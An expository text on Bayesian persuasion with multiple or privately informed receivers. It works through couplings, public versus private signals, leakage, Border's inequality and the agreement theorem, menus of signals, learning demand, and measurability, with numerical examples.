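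Suppose the prior probability of the good state is 1/3 and there are two receivers. Both gain 1 by adopting a good product. The first loses 1 by adopting a bad one, and the second loses 1.25. Their limits are 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the first and 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 for the second.

### Choosing the coupling

These limits say how often each receiver can adopt in the bad state, but not how often they adopt together. The sender is free to choose that, and three ways of doing it are:

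| Recommendations in the bad state | only 1 | only 2 | both | neither | at least one adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mutually exclusive | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| independent | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| nested | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the sender earns 1 when at least one receiver adopts, she should never recommend adoption to both in the bad state. If she needs both to adopt, she should recommend adoption to receiver 1 whenever she recommends it to receiver 2. This earns her 0.4 in the bad state, compared with 0.2 from independent draws. If she earns a fixed amount per adopter, all three couplings give her the same payoff, because each produces an average of 0.9 adopters in the bad state. Averaged over both states, her best payoff is 1/3 + (2/3)(0.9) = 0.933 when one adopter is enough and 0.6 when she needs both.

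In general, let V(S) be the sender's payoff when the set S of receivers adopts, and μ_S the probability that she recommends adoption to exactly that set in the bad state. The best coupling is worth

V⁺(a) = max Σ μ_S V(S),

where the probabilities μ_S add up to 1 and, for each receiver i, the sets containing him have total probability at most aᵢ. Her overall payoff is γV(everyone) + (1 − γ)V⁺(a).

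V⁺ is the concave closure of V. It is a concave envelope over a cube with one axis for each receiver's adoption probability. Each corner of the cube represents a set of adopters, and V gives the height at that corner. With two receivers, V⁺ is min(a₁ + a₂, 1) if the sender needs only one adopter and min(a₁, a₂) if the sender needs both.

We can check that a coupling is optimal by putting a price cᵢ ≥ 0 on each receiver's adoption. For any prices,

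V⁺(a) ≤ Σ aᵢcᵢ + the largest value of V(S) − Σ cᵢ over all sets S,

where the last sum runs over the receivers in S. When one adopter is enough, prices of 1 and 1 give the bound 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. When the sender needs both, prices of 0 and 1 give 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. By linear-programming duality, some prices always make the two sides equal.

### Which payoffs make the coupling easy

The program for V⁺ has few constraints but 2ⁿ variables, so its difficulty depends on V. Dughmi and Xu prove that finding the sender's best rule is about as hard as finding the set S that maximises V(S) minus a weight for each member. This also holds with many states.

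The problem is easy when V is supermodular, meaning that an extra adopter is worth at least as much when more receivers adopt. Suppose a coupling puts positive probability on two sets of adopters, neither of which contains the other. If the sender moves equal probability from these sets to their union and intersection, every receiver adopts as often as before and her payoff doesn't fall. Repeating this step makes the sets nested. She can therefore draw one random number between 0 and 1 and recommend adoption to everyone whose limit exceeds it.

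The coupling is also easy to compute when V depends only on the number of adopters. Suppose a project needs two of three partners, whose limits are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Any two partners include partner 2 or partner 3, so the project goes ahead in the bad state with probability at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The sender reaches this bound by recommending the project to partners 1 and 2 with probability 0.3, and to partners 1 and 3 instead with probability 0.2. Nested recommendations would give only 0.3, and independent ones about 0.40.

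With the limits in decreasing order, the largest probability that k receivers adopt is the smallest of 1 and the ratios

(a_{m+1} + … + a_n)/(k − m), for m from 0 to k − 1.

When the sender also values other numbers of adopters, the different group sizes share the same limits, so making one more likely leaves less room for the others. Babichenko and Barman handle this with a linear program of about n² variables, where n is the number of receivers. For thirty receivers, that is roughly 900 variables instead of a billion.

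If the receivers also share the same limit a, the sender needs only the concave envelope of her payoff as a function of the fraction who adopt, evaluated at a. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) derives its formula for this case in a similar way. With three partners who each have a limit of 0.5, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the fraction goes from 0 to 2/3, so its value at 0.5 is 0.75. In the bad state, the sender recommends adoption to two partners chosen at random with probability 0.75 and to nobody otherwise, so each partner hears "adopt" with probability 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5.

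The hard case is a submodular payoff, where each extra adopter adds less as the number grows. An example is a marketer persuading opinion leaders whose followers overlap. Given the prices, the problem is to choose which leaders are worth their price, considering whom the others already reach. Babichenko and Barman show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a share 1 − 1/e of V⁺, about 63 percent. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to this share.

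With two states, Dughmi and Xu guarantee the same share with a rule that doesn't use V. In the bad state, the sender recommends adoption to each receiver independently, with probability aᵢ. When one adopter out of two receivers was enough, this gave 0.7 out of 0.9, or 78 percent. The worst case is a sender who needs one adopter among n receivers, with n large and each receiver's limit equal to 1/n. Exclusive recommendations always produce an adopter, while independent ones do so with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The same expression appeared when the sender labelled options separately.

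With several bad states, the sender also has to choose how often to recommend adoption to each receiver in each bad state, and the best choice can depend on her payoff. Suppose the good state and two bad states, B₁ and B₂, are equally likely, and both receivers gain 1 in the good state. Receiver 1 loses 1 in B₁ and 3 in B₂, and receiver 2 loses 3 in B₁ and 1 in B₂. If the sender needs only one adopter, receiver 1 should adopt in B₁ and receiver 2 in B₂, so that someone always adopts. But if she needs both, these choices succeed only in the good state, with probability 1/3. Recommending adoption to both together with probability 1/4 in each bad state raises the probability of success to 1/2. Dughmi and Xu prove that, with m states, a rule that ignores V can't guarantee more than a share 1/√(m − 1) of the optimum.

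### When a receiver cares what the others do

The separate limits depend on each receiver caring only about his own action and the state. Suppose instead that a bad product costs the two receivers less if both adopt it, 0.8 and 1 respectively instead of 1 and 1.25. If receiver 2 adopts alone, his limit is still 0.4. If he adopts only together with receiver 1, it rises to 0.5, and receiver 1 is still willing to adopt because 0.8 × 0.5 is below 0.5. Receiver 2 therefore no longer has a single limit, because his obedience condition depends on how often the two adopt a bad product together.

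Receiver 2 also has to expect receiver 1 to obey. If receiver 1 refused, adopting would change receiver 2's payoff by 1/3 − (2/3)(0.5)(1.25) ≈ −0.08, so he would refuse too. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (2019) formalises this model by letting each receiver's payoff depend on the whole set of adopters. According to *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (2024), the sender may have to coordinate the receivers even when she knows nothing that they don't. She then has to find the best correlated equilibrium, a rule for private recommendations that each receiver is willing to follow if the others do.

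### When everyone hears the same message

A public message gives all receivers the same belief, so the sender can't recommend adoption to one and hide it from another. In the two-receiver example, receiver 1 adopts if the probability of the good state is at least 1/2, and receiver 2 if it is at least 5/9. If the sender needs both to adopt, she can announce "adopt" in the bad state with probability 0.4, the same as with private messages. If one adopter is enough, she can succeed in the bad state with probability at most 0.5, compared with 0.9 under private messages, because any public message that persuades receiver 2 also persuades receiver 1.

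Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2023), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, show that the sender loses nothing by using public signals if her payoff is supermodular and symmetric across receivers, and the receivers respond to beliefs in the same way. The best coupling then gives all receivers the same belief.

*Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) describes an election with three voters and three equally likely states. Voter 1 gets 1 from the sender's candidate in state A and −1 in the other two states. The same holds for voter 2 with state B and voter 3 with state C. The rival gives every voter −1/4 in every state. With no information, every voter expects −1/3 from the sender's candidate and votes for the rival. With full information, the candidate gets one vote. The sender does best by publicly ruling out one of the two false states at random.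 If the sender rules out A, voters 2 and 3 both expect 0 from the candidate and vote for them. The other cases are symmetric, so the candidate always wins by two votes to one.

If the candidate needs all three votes, no public message can win them. Each voter must put a probability of at least 3/8 on his own state, the one in which he likes the candidate. A public message gives all three voters the same beliefs, and three such probabilities add up to more than 1. Private recommendations can win all three votes with probability 5/6. In every state, the sender recommends her candidate to all three voters with probability 5/6 and otherwise only to the voter who likes the candidate in that state. A voter who receives this recommendation puts a probability of 1/(1 + 5/6 + 5/6) = 3/8 on his own state and votes for the candidate.

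Public signals are also harder to compute. The obedience conditions must hold for every receiver after every message, and a message may have to name an action for each of them. Dughmi and Xu show that it is NP-hard to come within any constant factor of the best public rule, even when the sender earns a fixed amount per adopter. With private signals, that problem splits into one knapsack problem per receiver. Castiglioni and colleagues find that the public problem stays hard even if receivers tolerate small losses from obeying. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed grows roughly like n to the power log n, and they give an algorithm that takes about that long.

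### When a message leaks

Private recommendations can fail if receivers talk to each other. When one adopter is enough, at least one receiver hears "don't adopt" in the bad state, and neither hears it in the good state, so hearing it reveals that the state is bad. If he tells the other receiver, both know the state is bad, and the sender no longer gets 0.9.

*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives an example with three buyers whose limits are 1, 0.5 and 0.001. A seller who sells k units earns k − 0.5√k. This payoff is supermodular, so she uses nested recommendations, which earn her about 0.90 in the bad state. But in that state the third buyer is almost always told "don't buy", and if he makes this public, her payoff falls to about 0.002.

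They repair the rule by having the seller sometimes say "don't buy" in the good state too. In that state, she recommends buying to each buyer independently with probability 1/2. In the bad state, she recommends buying to each non-empty set of buyers with 1/4 of the original probability. A buyer who hears "buy" and learns one other buyer's message still obeys, because that pair of messages has probability 1/4 in the good state. The seller now earns about 0.22 in the bad state, whoever leaks.

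The repair lowers her payoff in the good state from 2.13 to 0.94 if buyers follow their recommendations. Full disclosure is also immune to leaks and earns her 2.13 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. The repaired rule therefore does better than full disclosure only when the probability of the good state is below about 0.16.

Haghtalab and colleagues study what happens when each receiver may see up to k leaked messages. They prove that using a rule whose recommendations everyone still follows can reduce the sender's payoff by a factor of about 2ᵏ, capped at about n, if the payoff is supermodular. If the payoff is submodular, the factor grows only in proportion to k.

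### When only some receivers may act

A sender can sometimes recommend adoption to at most k receivers, for instance because she has only k units to sell. Within a state, she can find a coupling that respects this limit exactly when the receivers' adoption probabilities add up to at most k. So the problem can still be written in terms of each receiver's adoption probabilities, with one extra inequality for each state. If the receivers have private types, Border's inequality replaces this one.

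The limit matters most in the good state, where the sender can no longer recommend adoption to everyone. In the two-receiver example with k = 1, suppose she recommends adoption to receiver 1 with probability t in the good state and to receiver 2 otherwise. Obedience then caps the total probability of recommending adoption in the bad state at 0.5t + 0.4(1 − t), so she does best to set t = 1 and never recommend adoption to receiver 2. Someone adopts with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(0.5) = 0.667, compared with 0.933 without the limit.

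### Which joint beliefs are possible

Receivers with more than two actions may respond to the exact value of their beliefs, so the sender wants to know which combinations of beliefs she can produce. Arieli and colleagues prove that, given the state, she can still correlate the receivers' beliefs in any way, as long as each receiver's own beliefs would be possible if he were the only receiver. This holds because a receiver's posterior depends only on how often he gets his message in each state, not on what the others hear.

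The sender can therefore choose a distribution of beliefs for each receiver and then find the best way to couple those beliefs in each state. The coupling step is an optimal transport problem, like matching supplies to customers at the lowest cost. In one example, two workers each exert effort equal to their probability that a project is promising. The project is equally likely to be promising or not, and a manager wants at least one worker to stay motivated when it isn't.

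In the bad state, a worker's odds on the good state average at most 1, the prior odds. The larger of the two workers' odds is at most their sum, so it averages at most 2. Since effort is a concave function of the odds, o/(1 + o), the larger effort averages at most 2/3. The manager reaches this bound by encouraging both workers in the good state and one of them, chosen at random, in the bad state. An encouraged worker then puts the probability of the good state at 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

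The joint distribution of beliefs is harder to describe when we average over the states. Suppose that two states are equally likely and each of two receivers gets the right message with probability r, so his belief in the good state is either r or 1 − r. The receivers can disagree only if one of them gets the wrong message. Each does so with probability 1 − r, so they disagree with probability at most 2(1 − r), which is 1/2 for r = 0.75 and 0.2 for r = 0.9.

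The concave envelope solves the problem for a single receiver or a public signal, but it doesn't work for pairs of private beliefs. Suppose the good and bad states are equally likely, and a sender earns 1 if one receiver is certain of the good state and the other is certain of the bad one, and 0 otherwise. The envelope of her payoff over pairs of beliefs equals 1 at the prior, because the two pairs that earn her 1 average to the prior. But no signal can produce either pair, since one receiver would have to be certain of something false, so the sender always earns 0.

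A retailer who buys an antique from its owner and sells it to a collector wants their beliefs about its value to differ as much as possible. Arieli and colleagues show that if the antique is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 and both sides trade at their expected values, she should inform only one of them. If she informs the collector, she buys at 0.5 and sells at 1 whenever the antique is valuable, for an average profit of 0.25. This works only if the owner is naive, because otherwise he would infer from her offer that the antique is valuable.

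It is much easier to tell which distributions of beliefs are possible if we track only how many receivers hold each belief, not which ones. In an example by Arieli and Babichenko, two states are equally likely and every receiver ends up giving the good state a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. Each receiver holds the higher belief with probability 1/4 in the bad state and 3/4 in the good state, so these are also the average fractions of receivers who hold it. A distribution of the fraction with the higher belief is possible exactly when we can split it into two equally likely parts, one with average 1/4 and the other with average 3/4.

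With nine receivers, the number with the higher belief can be uniform between 0 and 9. It can't be uniform between 1 and 8, because even in the lower half of this distribution the average share is 2.5/9, or about 0.28, which is above 1/4. To produce a possible distribution, the sender draws the number from its distribution in the current state, then randomly picks that many receivers to have the higher belief.

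### Border's inequality and the agreement theorem

Lang gives a complete answer when each receiver has a belief about a different event and exactly one of these events happens. The three voters are an example, if we look at the probability that each one gives to his own state. Let xᵢ be receiver i's belief in his event, and choose a set Cᵢ of beliefs for each receiver. Lang's condition is

Σ E[xᵢ counted only when xᵢ is in Cᵢ] ≤ the probability that at least one xᵢ is in Cᵢ,

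with both sides equal to 1 when the sets contain all beliefs. This is Border's inequality with a receiver's belief in place of a bidder's chance of winning.

We can understand the condition by imagining a bookmaker who offers each receiver a ticket that pays 1 if his event happens. A receiver whose belief xᵢ is in Cᵢ buys the ticket and pays xᵢ for it. The bookmaker never pays out more than 1, and pays nothing if nobody buys, so the expected payout is at most the probability that somebody buys. Since each buyer pays his own belief, the expected receipts equal the expected payout, so they can't exceed this probability either.

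Conversely, if beliefs satisfy the condition, we can treat them as bidders' types. Border's theorem then gives a rule that picks a winner for each combination of beliefs, so that a bidder with type xᵢ wins with probability xᵢ. If we let the winner's event be the one that happens, every receiver's belief is correct.

The condition also shows that no private signal can win all three votes more often than 5/6. Let z be the probability of three votes and U the probability of at least one. The expected number of votes is at least 3z + (U − z). Every voter who supports the candidate has a belief of at least 3/8 in his own state, so Lang's condition gives

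(3/8)(2z + U) ≤ U,

and therefore z ≤ 5U/6 ≤ 5/6. The sender's rule reaches this bound. Under it, the bookmaker receives 9/8 when all three voters buy a ticket and 3/8 when only one does, which averages exactly 1.

When all three voters have a belief of 3/8, their beliefs in three exclusive events add up to 9/8. This is possible only because they don't know each other's beliefs. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on.

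Lang derives a version of this theorem for any number of receivers from Border's inequality. If beliefs r₁, …, rₙ are common knowledge, then whenever one receiver has his belief from the list, all the others have theirs. The probability that at least one receiver has his listed belief therefore equals the probability that any given receiver does. When Cᵢ = {rᵢ}, this probability cancels from the condition, leaving Σ rᵢ ≤ 1. Applying the condition to all other beliefs gives Σ rᵢ ≥ 1, so the sum is exactly 1. If there are two receivers, one betting on the good state and the other on the bad, they assign the same probability to the good state. If the three voters learned that they had all received the same recommendation, each would return to a belief of 1/3 and vote for the rival.

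The two-receiver case also gives the earlier bound on disagreement. Suppose receiver 1 buys a ticket on the good state when his belief in it is r, and receiver 2 buys a ticket on the bad state when his belief in it is r. Each buys half the time, so the receipts average r, and therefore somebody must buy with probability at least r. Nobody buys only when receiver 1 believes the state is probably bad and receiver 2 believes it is probably good, so this disagreement has probability at most 1 − r. The opposite disagreement has the same bound.

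Beliefs about the same event therefore can't be too negatively correlated, and beliefs about exclusive events can't be too positively correlated. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends the agreement theorem to receivers who have only approximate common knowledge that their posteriors lie in certain intervals. The bound on the gap between their posteriors depends on the widths of the intervals and on how far the receivers are from common knowledge.

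## Receivers who hold private information

A sender often doesn't know how good the news must be for the receiver to act. Suppose the state s lies between 0 and 1. A receiver of type r gains s − r by acting and nothing otherwise, so he acts if his expectation of s is at least r. Only he knows r, which is independent of the state, but the sender knows how types are distributed. Kolotilin, Mylovanov, Zapechelnyuk and Li solve this problem in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* by optimising over each type's expected gain.

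### Payoffs and action probabilities by type

Let q(r) be the probability that type r acts and U(r) his expected payoff. Each function determines the other. If a signal leads to a posterior mean m above r, type r gains m − r, which is the length of the stretch of types between r and m. All of those types would act on the same message. Averaged over messages, a type t above r falls in this stretch with probability q(t), so

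U(r) = ∫ q(t) dt, from t = r to t = 1.

Conversely, q(r) = −U′(r), because a small increase in r lowers the receiver's payoff by the same amount whenever he acts. Where U has a kink, some message leaves type r indifferent, and q(r) can be anything between the negatives of U's left and right slopes.

A function U must meet three conditions to be feasible:

- it is convex, since higher types act less often;
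- U(r) ≥ max(E[s] − r, 0), his payoff without information, because he can ignore the signal;
- U(r) ≤ E[max(s − r, 0)], his payoff if he knows the state.

These conditions are also sufficient. Given such a U, let 1 + U′(r) be the probability that the posterior mean is at most r. The two bounds meet at r = 0 and r = 1, so the slope of U starts at −1 or above and ends at 0. Convexity makes the slope rise in between, so 1 + U′ defines a proper distribution. U(r) equals the distribution's expected shortfall at r plus E[s] − r, so the upper bound on U is again the convex order condition. By Strassen's theorem, some signal therefore produces this distribution of posterior means.

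A designer who chooses q has to check that it satisfies the upper bound. Suppose the state is always 1/2, and consider q(r) = 1 − r. This function decreases in r and integrates to the expected state, 1/2, as required. But it would give type 1/2 a payoff of 1/8, which no signal can do, because the state always equals his cutoff and he gains nothing by acting.

When the state is uniform on [0, 1], the payoff under full disclosure is (1 − r)²/2. Compare three signals:

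| Signal | q(0.3) | q(0.6) | q(0.8) | U(0.3) | U(0.6) | U(0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| full disclosure | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| reveal states below 1/2, pool the rest | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.075 | 0 |

Pooling gives every state above 1/2 the same message, and the mean of these states is 0.75. Type 0.6 now acts in all of these states, including those between 0.5 and 0.6, where acting hurts him. Type 0.8 never acts. U follows the full-disclosure curve up to r = 1/2, then follows its tangent at that point until it reaches zero at r = 0.75, and stays at zero.

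### Asking the receiver for his type

The sender could also offer a menu of signals and let the receiver choose, which amounts to asking for his type. Suppose types 0.6 and 0.8 are equally likely and the sender wants the receiver to act as often as possible. If she knew the type, she would tell type 0.6 only whether the state is above 0.2, and type 0.8 only whether it is above 0.6. They would act with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.6 on average. But if she offers both signals on a menu, type 0.6 chooses the one meant for type 0.8, because it gives him an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and his own gives him nothing. Both types then act with probability 0.4.

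The conditions on U give the most that any menu can achieve. Let y and z be the action probabilities of types 0.6 and 0.8. Since q falls with r, every type between them acts with probability at least z, so U(0.6) ≥ 0.2z. Since U is convex, it lies above the line through its value at 0.6 with slope −y, and this line must therefore stay below the full-disclosure curve. The tightest point is r = 1 − y, where the requirement becomes U(0.6) ≤ 0.4y − y²/2. Together these give

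z ≤ 2y − 2.5y².

The average of y and z is largest at y = 0.6 and z = 0.3, where it equals 0.45. A single signal achieves this. The sender says "weak" for states below 0.4. Above 0.4, she says "strong" with probability (s − 0.4)/0.6 and "fair" otherwise. The mean state is 0.8 after "strong" and 0.6 after "fair", and each of these two messages has probability 0.3.

The same holds for every prior and every distribution of types. Each signal on a menu gives the receiver a payoff that is convex in r and lies between the two bounds. He picks the best signal for his type, so his payoff from the menu is the maximum of these payoffs, which is also convex and within the bounds. Some single signal therefore produces the same payoff. The slope of U determines the action probabilities, except for types who are indifferent, so the sender does equally well with the single signal.

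### When a menu helps

This argument fails with more than two actions, even if payoffs are linear, because one function of r no longer describes everything a type wants to know. The following example illustrates a general construction by Kolotilin and colleagues. A customer chooses between no subscription, a basic one and a premium one, and quality is uniform on [0, 1]. Customer A gains expected quality minus 0.3 by moving from none to basic, and expected quality minus 0.6 by moving from basic to premium. For customer B, these cutoffs are 0.4 and 0.75 instead. The seller earns 1 on a premium subscription and nothing on the others.

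If B has probability 0.6 or more, the best single signal pools the top half of qualities, and both customers buy premium half the time. The seller does better by offering a choice of two reports:

- whether quality is at least 0.46, between 0.3 and 0.4, or anything else;
- whether quality is below 0.46, between 0.46 and 0.5, or at least 0.5.

Customer A prefers the first report, by 0.3074 to 0.3072, and buys premium 54 percent of the time. Customer B is indifferent between the two reports, takes the second and buys premium 50 percent of the time. The first report shows A when basic is worth buying, at qualities where B would buy nothing anyway. The seller can therefore use this information to compensate A for a less precise message about high quality without attracting B.

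A menu can also help with two actions if payoffs aren't linear in the state or in any renumbering of it. Take three equally likely states and these gains from acting:

| Type | state 1 | state 2 | state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reluctant | −4 | −2 | 1 |
| keen | −1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

Signal X always recommends action in state 3 and does so half the time in state 2. Signal Y always recommends it in state 3 and does so a quarter of the time in state 1. The reluctant type gets zero from both, so he is willing to take X and acts with probability 1/2. The keen type gets 0.333 from X and 0.375 from Y, so he takes Y and acts with probability 5/12. Under any single signal, the keen type would act at least as often as the reluctant type, because any message that persuades the reluctant type also persuades the keen type. This difference between a menu and a single signal matters to a sender who wants only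 the reluctant type to act. With linear payoffs, the keen type would act at least as often under any menu too, since U is convex.

Even without linearity, a menu is no better than a single signal if there are only two states, or if every option reveals only whether the state is above some cutoff.

Independence matters because a receiver whose type is correlated with the state has his own prior. He behaves like an independent type whose gain in state s is s − r times the ratio of his type's probability in that state to its average probability. This product is generally not linear in s. Even with correlation, menus don't always help the sender. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, study a receiver whose type is private information about a project's quality. Under the best signal, each type accepts on an interval of qualities, and these intervals are nested,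 with wider ones for more optimistic types. The sender can't do better by asking for the type. *Optimal disclosure of information* (2023) finds that such nested intervals can be suboptimal with more than two actions. It optimises over distributions of posterior means subject to the convex order and n further linear constraints, and finds that each pooled interval needs at most n + 2 means. When n = 0, this is the bi-pooling limit of two.

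An optimal menu can be easier to find than the best single signal, even when the menu gives the sender a higher payoff. A single signal for all types may need a separate message for each combination of recommended actions, so five types with four actions each could require 4⁵ = 1,024 messages. A menu needs only five signals with four recommendations each. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) proves that, for finitely many types, a linear program of polynomial size finds an optimal menu. Infinitely many types raise questions of measurability.

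### When to pool the top

Return to two actions, linear payoffs and independent types. Suppose the sender gets 1 when the receiver acts, plus ρ times his payoff, and let g be the density of types. Her expected payoff is the integral of (q + ρU)g. If we replace q by −U′ and integrate by parts, it becomes

E[s]g(0) + ∫ U(r) I(r) dr, where I(r) = g′(r) + ρg(r).

The first term doesn't depend on the signal, so the sender wants U to be high where I is positive and low where I is negative. If she cares only about whether the receiver acts, ρ is zero and I is the slope of the density. With uniform types that slope is also zero, so every signal makes the receiver act with the same overall probability, E[s].

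Suppose I is positive below some type r₀ and negative above it, and take any feasible U. From the point (r₀, U(r₀)), draw the tangent to the full-disclosure curve that touches it at some x below r₀. Define a new function that follows the curve up to x, then the tangent until it reaches zero, and then stays at zero. Because U is convex and lies on or below the curve, it is no higher than the new function to the left of r₀ and no lower to the right. The new function is therefore at least as good for the sender. It is the receiver's payoff when states below x are revealed and those above are pooled, so the sender only has to choose x.

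This works for every prior and every constant ρ exactly when g is log-concave, meaning that g′/g never rises. Uniform densities and normal densities truncated to [0, 1] are log-concave. If g′/g never falls, the sender should pool the low states and reveal the high ones. An exponential density, proportional to e^(−λr), satisfies both conditions, so the best signal is always full disclosure (if ρ > λ) or no information (if ρ < λ). If I changes sign n times, the sender has to choose n numbers, the values of U at the points where the sign changes.

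For example, let the state be uniform, g(r) = 6r(1 − r) and ρ = 0. Full disclosure and no information both make the receiver act half the time. If the sender reveals the states below x and pools those above it, the pooled states have a mean of (1 + x)/2. The best threshold is x = 1/4, which makes the receiver act with probability 0.526. If the sender also cares about the receiver's payoff, with ρ = 1, the threshold rises to 0.42. She also reveals more if every type becomes more reluctant, since the pooled message must then be better news.

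Kolotilin and colleagues apply this result to censorship. Each media outlet endorses the government when the state is above the outlet's own cutoff and criticises it otherwise. By banning every outlet with a cutoff above x, the government reveals the states below x and pools the rest, so under a log-concave density it should close the most critical outlets. It gains nothing by limiting each reader to one outlet of his choice, because that is a menu. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya found in 2011 that access to NTV, Russia's only independent national channel in 1999, reduced the government party's vote that year. The model could also explain this finding if the government controlled access, because it would then have allowed NTV where its support was already low.

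A regulator can weaken the pooling by limiting what the sender can find out. *Delegated Information Provision* (Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser, 2026) lets the sender blur any permitted test before the receiver sees the result. It proves that some limit always makes the receiver better off if the type density has a single interior peak and the sender would otherwise reveal something. In the example, the regulator could permit only a test of whether the state exceeds 1/3. Without the limit, the sender would mix states between 1/4 and 1/3 into her good news. With it, she can't separate those states from the others below 1/3. The states below 1/3 average 1/6, so she gains nothing by mixing them in and reports the result honestly. The receiver's expected payoff rises from 0.127 to 0.133.

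The integral of U can be used only when payoffs are linear. In *Optimal information disclosure*, Kolotilin (2018) assumes only that higher types are more willing to act, and uses linear programming to find when full disclosure or no disclosure is optimal.

### Learning the distribution of types

A sender who is wrong about the distribution of receivers' types can choose a bad signal. *Dynamic Pricing and Advertising with Demand Learning* (Agrawal, Feng and Tang, 2023) gives an example with a product of quality 1 with probability 1/4 and quality 0 otherwise. A customer of type θ values the product at θ plus its expected quality, and the share of customers with types below θ is √θ. The seller's best plan is to charge 0.6 and use a signal that makes expected quality either 0 or 0.6, for a revenue of 0.329. If she thought that a third of customers had type 1 and the rest had type 0, a distribution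 with the same mean as the true one, she would disclose everything, charge 1 and earn 0.25.

Their paper, revised in August 2026, shows how the seller can learn the distribution of customer types from sales. She knows the prior and how each type values quality, but sees only whether each customer buys. In each of T rounds, she sets a price and a signal for a new customer, whose valuation is linear in quality. The method is reduced-form because the seller chooses a distribution of posterior means rather than a full signal.

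A price and a posterior mean determine a critical type, the lowest type that buys. Each sale or refusal is therefore one observation of demand at that type, so the seller has only one demand curve to learn. She keeps an optimistic estimate of demand at each of a finite list of critical types, chooses the price and distribution of posterior means that would earn the most if the estimates were right, and updates the estimates after each customer.

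The convex order makes the list hard to choose. If quality is almost always 0.47, for instance, no signal can restrict the posterior means to multiples of 0.1. The seller therefore adds the critical type for every combination of a price on her grid and a possible quality, so that full disclosure is always available.

The seller's total expected loss over T customers, compared with the best fixed price and signal, is at most of order T^(2/3)(m log T)^(1/3), where m is the number of quality levels. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on the loss per customer falls to a tenth when there are a thousand times as many customers. No method can improve on the power 2/3 in general. The proof of this limit uses a product of known quality, where only the price has to be learned, so it doesn't show that learning how to persuade at a fixed price is equally slow.

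The reduced form is not available when the receiver's private information is about the state. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, consider customers who also read a review site that the sender can't see. The sender knows the prior and everyone's payoffs, but not how the reviews depend on quality. To learn this, she repeatedly induces beliefs along a line from one that favours inaction to one that favours action. The frequency of action in each state jumps wherever a review starts or stops being decisive, and the size of the jump shows how common that review is in that state. The total loss over T rounds grows like T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The method works with full signals rather than action probabilities, and computing the final signal takes time exponential in the product of the number of states and the number of possible reviews.

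Some structure of this kind is necessary. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and followers who respond to it. If the leader knows nothing about the followers' possible payoffs and sees only their actions, no method can guarantee that her average loss goes to zero. If she learns each follower's type after the round, her total loss over T rounds can grow as slowly as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

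A designer can also avoid learning by choosing a signal that does well under any distribution. In *Simple and Robust Quality Disclosure*, Agrawal, Feng and Tang (2026) consider a platform that assigns products to percentile bands before the seller sets a price for each band. The seller's revenue is convex in the posterior mean, so full disclosure would be optimal. Five well-chosen bands, narrower towards the top, guarantee at least 91.7 percent of the optimal revenue for every prior and type distribution, compared with 83.3 percent for five equal bands. Bands defined by fixed quality levels can't guarantee more than half, however many there are, because nearly all products may fall into the same band.

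## Infinitely many states: measurability and existence

When the state can be any number between 0 and 1, the sums in the obedience constraints become integrals. Some functions have no integral, so the designer must choose action probabilities that are a measurable function of the state.

A uniform prior gives every interval a probability equal to its length, and it also gives a probability to every set that we can build from intervals in countably many steps. But the axiom of choice implies that some sets of states have no well-defined length. A function q is measurable if, for every number c, the set of states where q(s) ≤ c has a probability.

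Suppose the sender recommends action exactly when the state lies in a nonmeasurable set X, one with no well-defined length. For some such sets, every measurable subset of X has length 0 and every measurable set containing X has length 1. The receiver then can't tell whether she recommends action almost never or almost always, so his posterior after her recommendation and the average in his obedience constraint are undefined.

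Nobody writes down a non-measurable rule by accident, because continuous functions are measurable, and so is any function we get from measurable functions by arithmetic, comparisons and limits of sequences. With countably many states and a probability for each, every function is measurable. Measurability can fail when an argument chooses something separately in each of uncountably many states.

### From a function to a signal

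Let q(s) be a measurable function that gives the probability of recommending action in state s. The sender draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the state, and recommends action if the number is below q(s). The pairs of state and number that lead to this recommendation form the region under the graph of q, which is measurable because q is. For any measurable set B of states, the joint probability of B and a recommendation to act is the integral of q over B with respect to the prior. With several actions, the sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into subintervals whose lengths are the actions' probabilities in that state.

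Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1] and the receiver acts when his posterior mean is at least 0.7. Obedience to "act" requires

∫ (s − 0.7) q(s) ds ≥ 0.

The greedy rule recommends acting in states from 0.4 upward. The mean state after "act" is then exactly 0.7, and the receiver acts with probability 0.6. After "don't act" the mean is 0.2, so he follows that recommendation too. Because q is always 0 or 1, the sender doesn't need the random number.

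To see that 0.6 is the maximum, add 10/3 times the obedience integral to the frequency of action. For any obedient q, the frequency is at most

∫ q(s)(s − 0.4)/0.3 ds,

which is largest when q is 1 above 0.4 and 0 below. Its value is then 0.6.

### Choosing an action in every state

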